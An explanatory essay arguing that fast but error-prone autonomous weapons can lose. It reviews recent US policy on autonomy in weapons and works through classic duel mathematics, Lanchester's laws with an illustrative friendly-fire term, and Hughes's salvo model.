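# Why fast but unreliable autonomous weapons can lose

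## The argument that the faster side wins, and the reply to it

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. A few kinds have been in use for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US warships, can track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, and the Israeli Harpy drone circles over an area until it detects the signal of an air-defence radar, then dives on the radar. Cheap drones and software that recognises objects in camera images have since made it possible for such weapons to look for vehicles and people too. Governments have no common definition for use in international talks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of the US Congress. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a broad definition that would count the software that merges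 sensor feeds and picks targets as a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone that carries the explosive.

Many of these weapons have more than one mode. In semi-automatic mode, a weapon proposes a target and fires only if a person approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. The machinery may be identical, but if the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time, the weapon fires only in automatic mode. Officials usually describe semi-automatic operation as having a human "in the loop" and automatic operation as having a human "on the loop".

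Armed forces have several reasons to move to autonomous weapons, such as saving on crews, but speed is the most influential in military debate.

### The case for speed

Much of the vocabulary comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who worked out his ideas in briefings from the 1970s onwards. Boyd described fighting as a repeating cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act (OODA). A pilot sees something, fits it into a picture of the situation, chooses a response and carries it out, which changes the situation and starts the cycle again. A pilot who completes the cycle faster than his opponent keeps changing the situation before the opponent has finished reacting to the last change. The opponent is then responding to a situation that no longer exists, and after a few rounds he is confused as well as late. For whole forces, the same idea is called tempo, which is how fast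 a force goes from detecting something to acting on it, compared with its enemy.

Boyd put most weight on orienting, the step in his cycle at which experience, training and expectation turn observation into a judgement about what is going on. People who borrow the cycle often treat it as a contest of speed, but a force that quickly misjudges the situation takes the wrong action sooner.

Still, speed matters enormously in some fights. A warship's radar might pick up a low-flying missile as it comes over the horizon, 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 83 seconds. At 900 metres a second it arrives in 28. Within that time the crew must identify the object, launch an interceptor and leave the interceptor time to fly out. If an officer needs ten seconds to examine each radar track and approve a shot, one slow missile is manageable,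 but eight fired together take eighty seconds, nearly the whole flight. Eight fast missiles would arrive before the officer had approved the third shot. These figures are only illustrative, but no plausible amount of training would remove the difficulty.

Advocates of speed can add that approval needs a radio link whenever the person is not beside the weapon, and an enemy who jams the link can extend a ten-second delay indefinitely. They can also question how much judgement the person contributes. An officer with ten seconds and no information beyond the machine's display may do little more than agree with it, in which case the force loses little by removing the officer.

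In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, reportedly asked how the United States should respond if a competitor handed decisions to machines that turned out to decide faster, even if they decided badly. The worry has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by making a certain move whatever the other does, but both are worse off when both make it. If dropping human approval wins fights, a state will drop it to gain an edge over a rival who keeps it, and will also drop it to avoid falling behind a rival who has already done so. Both states can therefore end up without human approval even if neither wants that.

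All of this assumes that the faster machine's decisions help its owner on balance, which Work's wording leaves open. If quick, bad decisions do more harm than the time saved does good, a rival who drops human approval has hurt himself, and the sensible response is to let him continue. In theory, that removes the dilemma. In practice, a government may still copy what it wrongly believes is an advantage, so the race can continue for some time.

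### Speed in US policy

Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, used the slogan "Speed wins" in an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means agreement between what a system does and what people intend it to do. If he meant it that way, he was saying fairly bluntly that the department should accept machines that sometimes do the wrong thing.

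Hegseth was writing mainly about how fast the department adopts AI, though, which is different from how fast a weapon fires. The "decisive variables" he named are adoption rates and cycle time, and his orders include fielding the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A department can buy software quickly and install it in a weapon that waits for approval to fire, or it can buy nothing and leave an old gun in automatic mode.

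A procurement policy can end up determining a weapon's error rate, because it affects how much the weapon is tested. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must clear away "blockers", and he created a monthly board that can waive requirements not imposed by statute. If a new model arrives every few weeks, engineers have less time to learn how each one fails. One of the memo's flagship projects would develop AI agents for work running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

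The Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, directly addresses firing decisions. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its account. A new chapter describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them while a human monitors, which is roughly the step from semi-automatic to automatic mode. The doctrine adds that the speed of future war and the progress of rivals "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but it also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official's statement and the doctrine can both be true, because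 the official was describing current practice and the doctrine was discussing what future wars may require.

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from November 2012, and the department last revised it in January 2023, so far as is publicly known. It calls for designs that allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes from the Congressional Research Service. This standard is looser than requiring a human decision for every shot. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version to reporters, told them that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. It does require senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons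 before formal development and again before fielding, according to the department's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. A department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. That is hard to reconcile with Horowitz's description if "in the loop" means approving each attack.

Policy has changed since January, though more in its aims than in its known rules. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. He ordered faster adoption of AI but also insisted on systems that are reliable, robust and controllable. The 90 days ended on 3 September. It is unclear whether a new version came out, so the 2023 version is the latest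 confirmed one.

Other steps have favoured speed. On 28 September Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons, though he left the existing rules on their operational use unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Two days later he ordered planning for an Autonomous Warfare Command, with a target date of 1 October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders had issued near-term deadlines for the command by early December.

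Diplomacy has pushed weakly in the other direction. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and China's president Xi Jinping had agreed on 19 November 2026 that no major military operation should rest on an AI decision alone. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, points out that he gave no details and that China's own account mentions no specific limits on military systems. It is unclear whether human approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether someone would have to confirm each strike. In Geneva the same month, the 128 states in the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons over two years, and avoided the word "negotiate". Washington had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text, according to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter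 that draws on press reports.

### The reply

Critics of the speed argument can accept that seconds matter and still object that speed multiplies whatever a weapon does, including its mistakes. Suppose a crew in semi-automatic mode judges ten unidentified aircraft an hour and gets one in fifty wrong. It makes an error about every five hours, which gives somebody time to notice and order a halt. A machine with the same error rate that judges two hundred aircraft an hour in a crowded sky makes four errors in the first hour. The machine makes more errors only if there are more aircraft to judge. If the sky holds only ten, it makes no more errors than the crew, but it makes them sooner, with less chance for anyone to step in.

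Trump's memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions", and uses a separate term, robustness, for holding up when conditions change. This distinction helps engineers write specifications, but it is less useful in combat, where the enemy chooses many of the conditions. In war, a weapon's reliability has to mean how often it does what it should under real conditions, including those the enemy creates.

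Unreliable weapons can lose a war for their owner in at least two ways, which need different evidence. A force can lose the exchange of fire by wasting missiles on decoys, empty sea and hurried shots that miss, so that its launchers are empty when the real attack comes. It can also shoot at its own side, which soldiers call fratricide or friendly fire, as US Patriot air-defence batteries did when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Besides the loss of the crew, pilots stop trusting the defences beneath them, and commanders may restrict the weapon or turn it off, which leaves the force without its protection.

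The faster side can also win its fights and lose politically, by killing bystanders, provoking a state that was staying out, or exhausting the support of allies and voters. Hitting the wrong target does political damage whether a person or a machine chose it. NDTV notes that the revised targeting doctrine, which adds material on limiting civilian harm, came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. NDTV's account does not link the strike to an autonomous weapon.

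Speed compensates for some kinds of error much better than others. It helps against random misses, which vary from one shot to the next because of gusts, faulty fuses or a target's lucky turn, since a faster weapon can fire more shots in the same time. If each shot has a kill probability (the chance of destroying the target) of one half, two independent shots destroy the target 75 per cent of the time and three destroy it 87.5 per cent of the time.

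In a systematic misreading, the software mistakes one type of object for another whenever certain circumstances recur, such as when a friendly aircraft descends at a particular angle. Firing again does not correct the mistake and only makes the friendly crew more likely to die. Every battery running the same software is also liable to repeat the error in the same circumstances. Human operators misread things too, often more badly, but different people tend to make different mistakes.

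Provoked errors are those an enemy causes on purpose, with jamming, false signals, decoys or an altered appearance. They become more frequent as the enemy learns what fools the machine, so a test range cannot measure a fixed rate for them. US policy has recognised this problem for years. FAS's *weapons autonomy*, a note from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the US directive's list of causes of failure, which includes jamming, spoofing (sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real), decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The Department of Defense also requires fresh approval for modified versions of an approved weapon if, among other things, the expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially, which implies that a good test result can go out of date.

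Support for speed is strongest in Hegseth's Pentagon and among military writers who expect AI to transform the pace of battle. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, published by INSS at the National Defense University in Washington, forecasts "a decisive transformation in the tempo and topology of operational engagement". The best-known critic on grounds of reliability is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, whose tools the Pentagon has used on its classified networks. He maintains that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against that use, and the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions". Anthropic sued. Some military officers also urge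 caution. AP reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force, which falls short of opposing it.

Many of the most vocal opponents make a moral argument instead. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons because he finds them "morally repugnant", and lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross object to an algorithm making life-and-death decisions. Their objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake, whereas the military reply depends on error rates, on who can raise them, and on how much a lost second matters in a particular fight.

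## Firing first or hitting more often in a duel

The effect of losing a second is easiest to calculate for two opponents who shoot at each other until one is dead. Researchers working for the US military developed much of the mathematics of such duels between the late 1940s and the 1960s, partly to compare weapons. Their models leave out most of a real battle, but they show exactly how much accuracy a side can give up to shoot sooner.

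### Taking turns

In *The Mathematical Analysis of a Simple Duel*, Groves (1964) of the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories considered two opponents, A and B, who each fire twice a minute. A shoots first and B replies 15 seconds later, so their shots alternate. Each of A's shots has a kill probability of 0.3, and each of B's has 0.4. The duel could represent two tanks that have just come into view of each other.

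A wins with the first shot 30 per cent of the time. To win with the second, A must miss, B must miss, and A must then hit, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3. Every further exchange multiplies the figure by another 0.7 × 0.6. Adding up all the exchanges gives A's overall chance:

pA / (1 − (1 − pA)(1 − pB))

where pA and pB are the two kill probabilities. Here that is 0.3 / 0.58, or 51.7 per cent, and B wins the other 48.3 per cent. B is a third more accurate and still loses slightly more often than not.

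The break-even point follows from a single exchange. A fires first and kills with probability pA. B gets to shoot only if A misses, so B kills with probability (1 − pA) × pB. These chances are equal when pB = pA / (1 − pA). If A's kill probability is 0.1, B needs only 0.11 to make up for going second. At 0.3 B needs 0.43, at 0.4 B needs 0.67, and at 0.5 B must never miss. Above 0.5 even perfect accuracy is not enough for B, because A wins most duels before B fires.

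Firing first helps most when the shooter is already accurate. If both sides have the same kill probability p, the one who fires first wins with probability 1 / (2 − p). That is 53 per cent when p is 0.1, barely an advantage, but 67 per cent when p is 0.5 and 91 per cent when p is 0.9. Advocates of speed therefore have a good case for modern guided missiles, provided that the missiles perform as well in combat as they did in tests.

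The same formula shows how much accuracy a side should give up to fire first. If A fires first against an opponent with a kill probability of 0.6, A needs a kill probability of only 0.375 to win half the duels. If hurrying lowers A's kill probability below 0.375, firing first no longer makes up for the lost accuracy.

### Rates of fire and a head start

Real weapons rarely fire in strict alternation. In Groves's second case, A fires five shots a minute, each with a kill probability of 0.2. B fires two shots a minute, each with a kill probability of 0.8, but starts 30 seconds late. A fires three shots before B's first, and the chance that at least one of them kills is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8 per cent. A wins 53.2 per cent of the duels and B wins 45.8 per cent. In the remaining 1.1 per cent, they kill each other with simultaneous shots.

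On its own, this result favors the faster gun, but 30 seconds is a very long head start. Groves did not publish results for shorter ones, though his method makes them easy to calculate. The last row of the table below is his, and the other three are new calculations for the same two guns.

| B's delay | A wins | B wins | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 73.2% | 16.2% |
| 10 seconds | 28.5% | 71.5% | 0% |
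| 20 seconds | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| 30 seconds | 53.2% | 45.8% | 1.1% |

A ten-second head start, the time an officer might take to approve a shot, nearly triples A's chance of winning, but A still loses most of the duels. A's chance of winning rises in steps because A fires only every 12 seconds. Head starts of 13 and 23 seconds both allow two shots before B replies. Deciding a second faster helps only if it gives the weapon time to fire another round.

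If the head start stays at ten seconds, A gains more from doubling its kill probability than from doubling its rate of fire. Doubling the rate of fire to ten shots a minute raises its chance of winning from 28.5 to 45.2 per cent. Doubling the kill probability to 0.4 instead raises it to 49.8 per cent. A higher kill probability helps more because it improves every shot, including the first, while a higher rate of fire does not make the first shot come any sooner.

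In Groves's third example, the slower, more accurate side fires first. Side A fires once every two minutes with a kill probability of 0.2. Side B starts ten seconds later and fires once every 90 seconds with a kill probability of 0.1. A wins 63.7 per cent of the time, and a simpler model shows that the head start contributes little to that result.

### When the timing of shots is random

Groves's guns fire at fixed intervals. *Stochastic Duels* (1963), published a year earlier by Trevor Williams and Clinton Ancker, instead lets the time between shots vary at random. Both sides start with unloaded weapons and have unlimited ammunition, and each has a fixed kill probability per shot. Ancker had begun working on the problem in 1955, when colleagues at a US operations research office were comparing weapons by playing out simulated duels by hand, and he wanted a formula that would make this unnecessary.

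The solution depends on a trick that Ancker (1966), in *The Status of Developments in the Theory of Stochastic Duels*, explains in his review of the field. Imagine that A and B shoot at separate, harmless targets, and that whoever hits first wins. The odds are the same as in the duel, since all that matters is whose killing shot comes sooner. If the gaps between shots follow an exponential distribution, which means that a shot is equally likely to come at any moment however long ago the last one was, A's killing shots arrive at an average rate of rA × pA, where rA is A's number of shots per minute. A's chance of winning is its share of the two sides' combined rates:

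rA·pA / (rA·pA + rB·pB)

For the guns in Groves's third example, this gives A 60 per cent with no head start, close to the 63.7 per cent he found with one. For the guns in the table, it gives A 38.5 per cent, far better than the 10.6 per cent in the first row. Most of that gap comes from the unloaded start, because B's gun is slow but deadly and B is at a great disadvantage if it cannot fire at once. Ancker warned that starting with loaded instead of unloaded weapons could change the outcome drastically.

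This formula depends only on the product of rate of fire and kill probability, so ten shots a minute at 0.1 are equivalent to two shots a minute at 0.5. A fast, unreliable weapon is therefore no worse than a slow, reliable one if it fires fast enough. This is probably the best mathematical argument for accepting errors in exchange for speed, but it relies heavily on the assumption of unlimited ammunition.

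*Stochastic Duels with Limited Ammunition Supply* (Ancker, 1963) drops the assumption of unlimited ammunition to cover cases such as a tank or an interceptor aircraft, where space is limited. If A has only n rounds and B has plenty, A's chance of winning is its chance with unlimited ammunition multiplied by 1 − xⁿ, where x = (1 − pA) × rA / (rA + rB·pB) is the probability that A fires its next shot before B kills it, and misses. When x is close to 1, A is likely to run out of ammunition without killing B.

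Against an opponent that scores one kill a minute on average, each of the two equally good weapons above wins half its duels if it has unlimited ammunition. With four rounds, the accurate weapon wins 49.4 per cent of its duels and the fast one 27.6 per cent, according to Ancker's formula. The fast weapon needs 22 rounds to do as well as the accurate one does with four. That difference hardly matters for a machine gun, but it does for a launcher that holds a handful of expensive interceptors.

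Long-range weapons also have a flight time, which faster decisions cannot shorten. While A's projectile is in flight, B can fire a killing shot. If firing times are random, a flight time of τ multiplies A's chance of winning by exp(−rB·pB·τ), according to Ancker's review. Against the same opponent, a 30-second flight cuts an even chance to about 30 per cent. Slow missiles reduce B's chance in the same way, so a force can gain as much from a faster missile as from a faster decision.

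### Waiting for a better shot

So far each weapon has had a fixed kill probability. Often, though, a shot is more likely to hit at closer range, so each side has to choose between firing now and waiting for a better chance. Mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, studied such games of timing extensively between 1948 and 1952. In the standard version, two duellists with one bullet each walk towards each other, and their hit probabilities rise from zero to certainty at point-blank range.

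In the noisy duel, each duelist has one bullet and hears the other's shot. If A fires and misses, B knows that A's gun is empty, walks up and kills him. Teraoka (1979), in *A Single-Bullet Duel with Uncertain Information Available to the Duelists*, gives A a score of +1 if only A survives and −1 if only B does. If A fires first with hit probability pA, A's average score is pA − (1 − pA), or 2pA − 1. If B fires first with hit probability pB, A's average score is 1 − 2pB. A prefers firing now to being fired at now when 2pA − 1 is greater than 1 − 2pB, which simplifies to pA + pB > 1. The same condition applies to B.

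Suppose that at some moment A would hit with probability 0.45 and B with probability 0.3. If A fires, A wins 45 per cent of the time. If B fires, A wins whenever B misses, which is 70 per cent of the time, so A should wait. Later the probabilities have risen to 0.75 and 0.55, and A wins 75 per cent of the time by firing but only 45 per cent by letting B fire. Each does better if the other shoots first until the two probabilities add up to 1, and after that each does better by shooting first. Anyone who plans to wait beyond that point can expect the other to fire just before him, so both should fire when the sum reaches 1. If pA and pB are their hit probabilities at that moment, A's chance of winning is pA whichever of them fires, because 1 − pB equals pA.

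Being able to fire without delay helps a duellist only if he still waits for the right moment. Suppose two equally accurate duellists approach each other, so that the best time to fire is when each would hit half the time. If A needs somebody's approval and cannot fire until the hit probability is 0.65, an opponent who knows this will wait until just before that point, and A's chance of winning falls from 50 to 35 per cent. It also falls to 35 per cent if A can fire at any time but does so too soon, when the hit probability is only 0.35.

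The right moment to fire also depends on the opponent's accuracy. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2023) models each duellist's hit probability as an accuracy score divided by the distance. If both duellists score 10, both should fire at 20 paces. If one scores 10 and the other 30, both should fire at 40 paces. The less accurate duellist has only a 25 per cent chance of hitting from there, but waiting would only help his opponent.

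The duellists may also misjudge each other. A benefits if B overrates him, because B will then fire earlier and less accurately. If both score 10 but B believes that A scores 20, B fires at 30 paces and hits only a third of the time, which gives A two chances in three of winning. An exaggerated reputation for speed and accuracy can thus provoke an opponent into firing too early.

Detecting the enemy in time can matter more than firing first or hitting more often. Sweat's *A Single-Shot Noisy Duel with Detection Uncertainty* (1971) describes a duel in which Red sees Blue from the start, but Blue detects Red only at some random distance, and Red never learns when that has happened. Blue cannot fire until it detects Red, so in such a duel a better sensor may help Blue more than faster decisions.

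### Silent guns

In the silent duel neither side learns whether the other has fired. Yanovskaya's entry *Duel* in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* gives the payoffs for the noisy and silent versions. After a noisy miss the opponent walks up and shoots at point-blank range, but after a silent miss he does not know that he is safe, so he fires when he had planned to and may miss too. For two equally good duellists, the rule of waiting until each would hit half the time therefore no longer works. If B follows it, A can fire a moment earlier and win half the time. In the other half B still shoots but misses half the time, so A dies in only a quarter of the duels.

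An opponent can use the same trick against any predictable firing time, so each marksman should choose his moment at random. *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize* (Alpern and Howard, 2017) gives the classic solution for two equal marksmen. Neither fires until his hit probability reaches one third. From there to point-blank range, the density of shots at hit probability h is 1 / (4h³), so shots are far more common early on. By that formula, 62.5 per cent of shots come before the hit probability reaches one half, which is when both would fire in the noisy duel. The average hit probability of a shot is still one half.

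The lower limit of one third can be checked by hand. A duellist who fires before his opponent, when his chance of hitting is h, wins with probability h. If he misses, he dies with probability one half, which is his opponent's average chance of hitting. His expected score is h − (1 − h) / 2, which is zero when h is one third and negative below it. Hiding one's shots makes it sensible to fire earlier, but not before this point. Shapley (1949) proved in *Note on Duels with Continuous Firing* that players in certain duels need not randomise if they can vary their rate of fire continuously.

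Radars that detect launches make modern combat noisier, in this sense, than a fight between hidden opponents. A force has more reason to shoot early if it cannot tell whether the enemy has already fired.

### What the duels leave out

All these calculations assume that misses are random, which leaves out software that systematically misreads certain targets. In Groves's first duel, A fires first with a kill probability of 0.3 and wins 51.7 per cent of the time. If A's software instead recognised B in only half of all duels, and then killed with probability 0.6 per shot, the average kill probability on the first shot would still be 0.3. A test report that gave only this average would not distinguish the two weapons. Yet A would now win only 39.5 per cent of duels, because firing again achieves nothing in the half where its software never recognises B.

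Most battles also involve far more than two opponents, and the results change when whole forces fight. Even for two, as Ancker's review points out, the mathematics of random duels covers only what happens once shooting has begun, after the tactical decisions have been made. Nobody in these models has to decide whether the other party is an enemy, or hold fire to gather more evidence. If ammunition is unlimited, a miss only delays the shooter until the next shot. If it is limited, a miss also wastes a round, but the stray round still does no harm. The models include no friendly aircraft or bystanders, so a side that fires first at everything it detects is not penalized for hitting the wrong target.

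## Firing first or hitting more often between whole forces

Numbers matter more in a battle than in a duel because several shooters can fire at one target. Lanchester (1916), a British engineer who wanted to show the value of concentrating aircraft, worked out how much they matter in *Aircraft in Warfare*. His equations became the standard starting point for combat mathematics. According to Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, a US naval lieutenant, J. V. Chase, had derived equivalent equations in 1902, but the navy kept his paper secret until 1972.

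### Aimed fire

Let A and B now stand for the numbers of shooters on two sides. All of them are in range of each other, and each aims at one particular enemy and moves on when that enemy falls. Each A shooter fires rA shots a minute with kill probability pA, so it kills kA = rA × pA enemies a minute, the same product that decides a duel with random firing times. The two forces shrink at these rates:

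dB/dt = −kA·A

dA/dt = −kB·B

Here dB/dt is the change in B's numbers per minute. Dividing one equation by the other and adding up the changes shows that kA·A² − kB·B² stays the same throughout the battle. The side with the larger k × numbers² at the start therefore wins. This is Lanchester's square law, in which a force's strength is its rate of fire times its kill probability times the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because an extra shooter adds fire and also gives the enemy one more target to spread its fire over.

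Suppose two equally good forces have 1,000 men each. If they all fight at once, the result is a draw. If one force catches the other split in half and fights each half separately, it destroys the first 500 and has 866 men left, then destroys the second 500 and has 707 left, a total loss of 293.

Under Lanchester's law, firing faster strengthens a force less than the rate of fire suggests. Lanchester imagined a machine-gunner who does as much damage as sixteen riflemen and asked how many gunners could replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen. The answer is 250, not the 63 that simple division gives, because four times as much enemy fire falls on each gunner, who lasts only a quarter as long. Better accuracy has the same limited effect because it enters the formula in the same place as rate of fire.

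### Fire without a target

The square law assumes that shooters can see individual enemies and know when one is dead. If they know only that the enemy is somewhere on a ridge, they can do no better than fire into the area, and a shot is then more likely to hit somebody when more people are there. Lanchester's equations for this case are:

dB/dt = −cA·A·B

dA/dt = −cB·A·B

The constant cA is A's rate of fire times the chance that one shot into the area kills any given enemy. Now cA·A − cB·B stays the same throughout, so a force's strength is proportional to its numbers, not their square. This is called the linear law. In the example above, the 1,000 men would lose 500 destroying the first half of the enemy force, and the remaining 500 would then fight the second half to mutual destruction. If they could see and aim at individual targets, 707 would survive.

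Rapid fire is worth relatively more under the linear law, as Lanchester noticed. The machine-gunner in his example comes close to replacing sixteen riflemen, because the enemy can no longer single him out. A force that cannot find its targets therefore has a reason to shoot faster, but a force that could find them with a little more time has a stronger reason to look. Haste can also push a force towards the linear law, if its weapons keep shooting at wrecks or cannot tell real targets from empty ones.

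### Adding friendly fire

Lanchester's equations have no friendly fire in them, but a term for it is easy to add. Suppose that each A shooter also kills φ (phi) members of its own side per minute:

dA/dt = −kB·B − φ·A

This is a simple extension for illustration. It is not part of Lanchester's theory, and no battle data stand behind it.

Take two forces of 100 in which each shooter kills one enemy an hour. A then switches to a faster weapon that kills two. With no friendly fire, A destroys B and has 71 shooters left. If each of A's shooters also kills φ of its own side an hour, then at equal numbers A loses 1 + φ per shooter per hour and B loses 2. When φ = 1 these losses are equal, so the two forces shrink at the same rate and A gains nothing from its faster weapon. In general, if the two forces had the same size and kill rate before the change, the gain disappears once φ equals the increase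 in A's kill rate, kA − kB.

| φ (own side killed per shooter per hour) | Own side killed per 10 enemies | 100 against 100 | A shooters needed to match 100 of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A wins with 71 left | 71 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | A wins with 41 left | 84 |
| 1 | 5 | Draw | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | B wins with 47 left | 137 |

In the second row, friendly fire kills 25 of A's shooters, but A ends the battle with 30 fewer survivors than it would have had otherwise. B kills the other five because it survives longer without those 25 shooting at it.

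In the table, a weapon that doubles the kill rate can kill one friend for every four enemies and still win comfortably. At the break-even point, half of A's casualties come from its own side. Whether a real force gets near that point depends on measured fratricide rates and on how many friends are within reach of its weapons. A missile battery with only enemy aircraft in front of it, for example, has a φ of zero. The extension may overstate the fast weapon's advantage because it keeps φ constant. As enemies die, friends make up a growing share of what the weapon's sensors detect, so φ could rise during the battle.

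### Missiles that arrive together

Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, thought Lanchester's equations unsuited to modern fleets. Gunfire wears ships down gradually, whereas missiles come in a salvo, a group fired together that the defence must meet all at once. Hughes proposed these equations for one exchange of salvos:

ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

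ΔA = (βB − a₃A) / a₁

- A and B are the numbers of ships on each side.
- ΔA and ΔB are the ships each side loses. Neither can be less than zero or more than the side has.
- α and β are the numbers of well-aimed missiles that each A ship and each B ship fires. A missile is well aimed if it would hit unless the target does something about it.
- a₃ and b₃ are the numbers of well-aimed missiles that each A ship and each B ship can stop.
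- a₁ and b₁ are the numbers of hits needed to put one A ship or one B ship out of action.

Hughes counted ships put out of action rather than ships sunk, because a crippled ship can no longer shoot. Sinking a ship takes roughly two to four times as many hits as putting it out of action.

Suppose each side has three ships, each with four missiles and three interceptors, and one hit puts a ship out of action. If A fires first and all its missiles are well aimed, 12 arrive and B stops nine. The other three put all of B's ships out of action before they can fire back.

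Now suppose A fires just as early but only 75 per cent of its missiles are well aimed, perhaps because it fired before it had located B's ships properly. Nine well-aimed missiles arrive, and B stops them all and takes no damage. B then fires 12 well-aimed missiles of its own. A stops nine, and the other three put A's whole force out of action.

The results between these extremes show how sharp the threshold is. In every row, B fires back all its remaining missiles, and all are well aimed.

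| A's well-aimed missiles, out of 12 | B ships lost | Missiles in B's reply | A ships lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The tenth missile accounts for nearly all the difference in outcome because it removes one B ship. The two that remain can fire only eight missiles, fewer than A's nine interceptors can stop. Raising accuracy from 75 to 83 per cent therefore lets A finish the battle with a second salvo instead of being totally defeated.

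The same threshold makes firing first very valuable to a force that is already reliable. If both sides fire 12 well-aimed missiles at the same moment, both lose all three ships, but if A fires just before B, A loses none. A commander at 83 per cent accuracy who waited for 100 per cent would take a great risk for little gain. At 75 per cent, firing now is sure to fail, so waiting is better even if B will probably fire first.

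Speed can also catch the enemy unready. Hughes's fuller version of the equations multiplies each side's defences by a readiness factor between 0 and 1. If only two-thirds of B's interceptors are ready when A's early salvo arrives, B stops six missiles instead of nine, and a salvo that is only 75 per cent accurate puts all three B ships out of action. The result is the same if B's crews are alert but approve each interception so slowly that every ship launches two interceptors instead of three. In that second case, automatic mode would save B's whole force. This is a better argument for fast machines than any that applies to the attacker, provided the defences do not shoot at the wrong things.

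Hughes concluded that a fleet wins handsomely only by "attacking effectively first". He based this partly on the aircraft carrier battles of 1942, in which, by his estimate, one carrier's aircraft could on average put one enemy carrier out of action. If three carriers face two and the three strike first, they put both enemy carriers out of action and lose nothing. If the two strike first, they leave one enemy carrier, which is then outnumbered. If both sides strike at once, the larger force wins but loses two carriers, whereas under Lanchester's square law it would lose only about three-quarters of one. Of the 23 carriers Hughes counted in the four big carrier battles of 1942, 13 were put out of action. By the one carrier battle of 1944, US fighters and anti-aircraft guns had become so effective that he had to include defences explicitly in the equation to match the result.

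*An Analysis of Small Navy Tactics Using a Modified Hughes' Salvo Model* (Tiah, 2007) also found that first strikes did well when some missiles could get past defences that still had interceptors left. It modelled a small navy's four good frigates against twelve weaker corvettes. If the frigates stayed together and exchanged salvos, they lost all four ships and put 54 per cent of the corvettes out of action. If they spread out, surprised the enemy and replaced a third of their defences with 50 per cent more offensive power, they put all twelve corvettes out of action and lost two frigates. The two cases differ in three ways, so comparing them does not show how much surprise contributed. Tiah attributed the surprise to better scouting, which let the frigates' side find the enemy first and know where to aim, and faster firing decisions would not have replaced that.

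### Averages and luck

Hughes's equations use averages, so 12 missiles with 75 per cent accuracy always produce nine well-aimed ones, whereas the number in a real salvo varies. Michael Armstrong, a Canadian operations researcher, built a version in which each missile succeeds or fails at random. In *A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat*, he warns that the average number of surviving ships can be "highly misleading" about what is likely to happen.

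*A Verification Study of the Stochastic Salvo Combat Model* (Armstrong, 2011) gives an example in which an attacker fires six missiles, each with a 67 per cent chance of being accurate. The defender has six ships and tries to stop three of the missiles, with a 67 per cent chance each time. Each hit destroys about a third of a ship. Over 50,000 simulated battles, the defender lost 0.68 ships on average, but it lost nothing in 14 per cent of the battles and more than about 1.5 ships in 5 per cent.

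Luck matters even more near a threshold. In the three-ship battle, if each of A's missiles independently has a 75 per cent chance of being well aimed, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least ten of the 12 will be. Firing early at 75 per cent is therefore a bad gamble but not a certain defeat, and a commander who expects the enemy to fire within seconds might reasonably take that risk.

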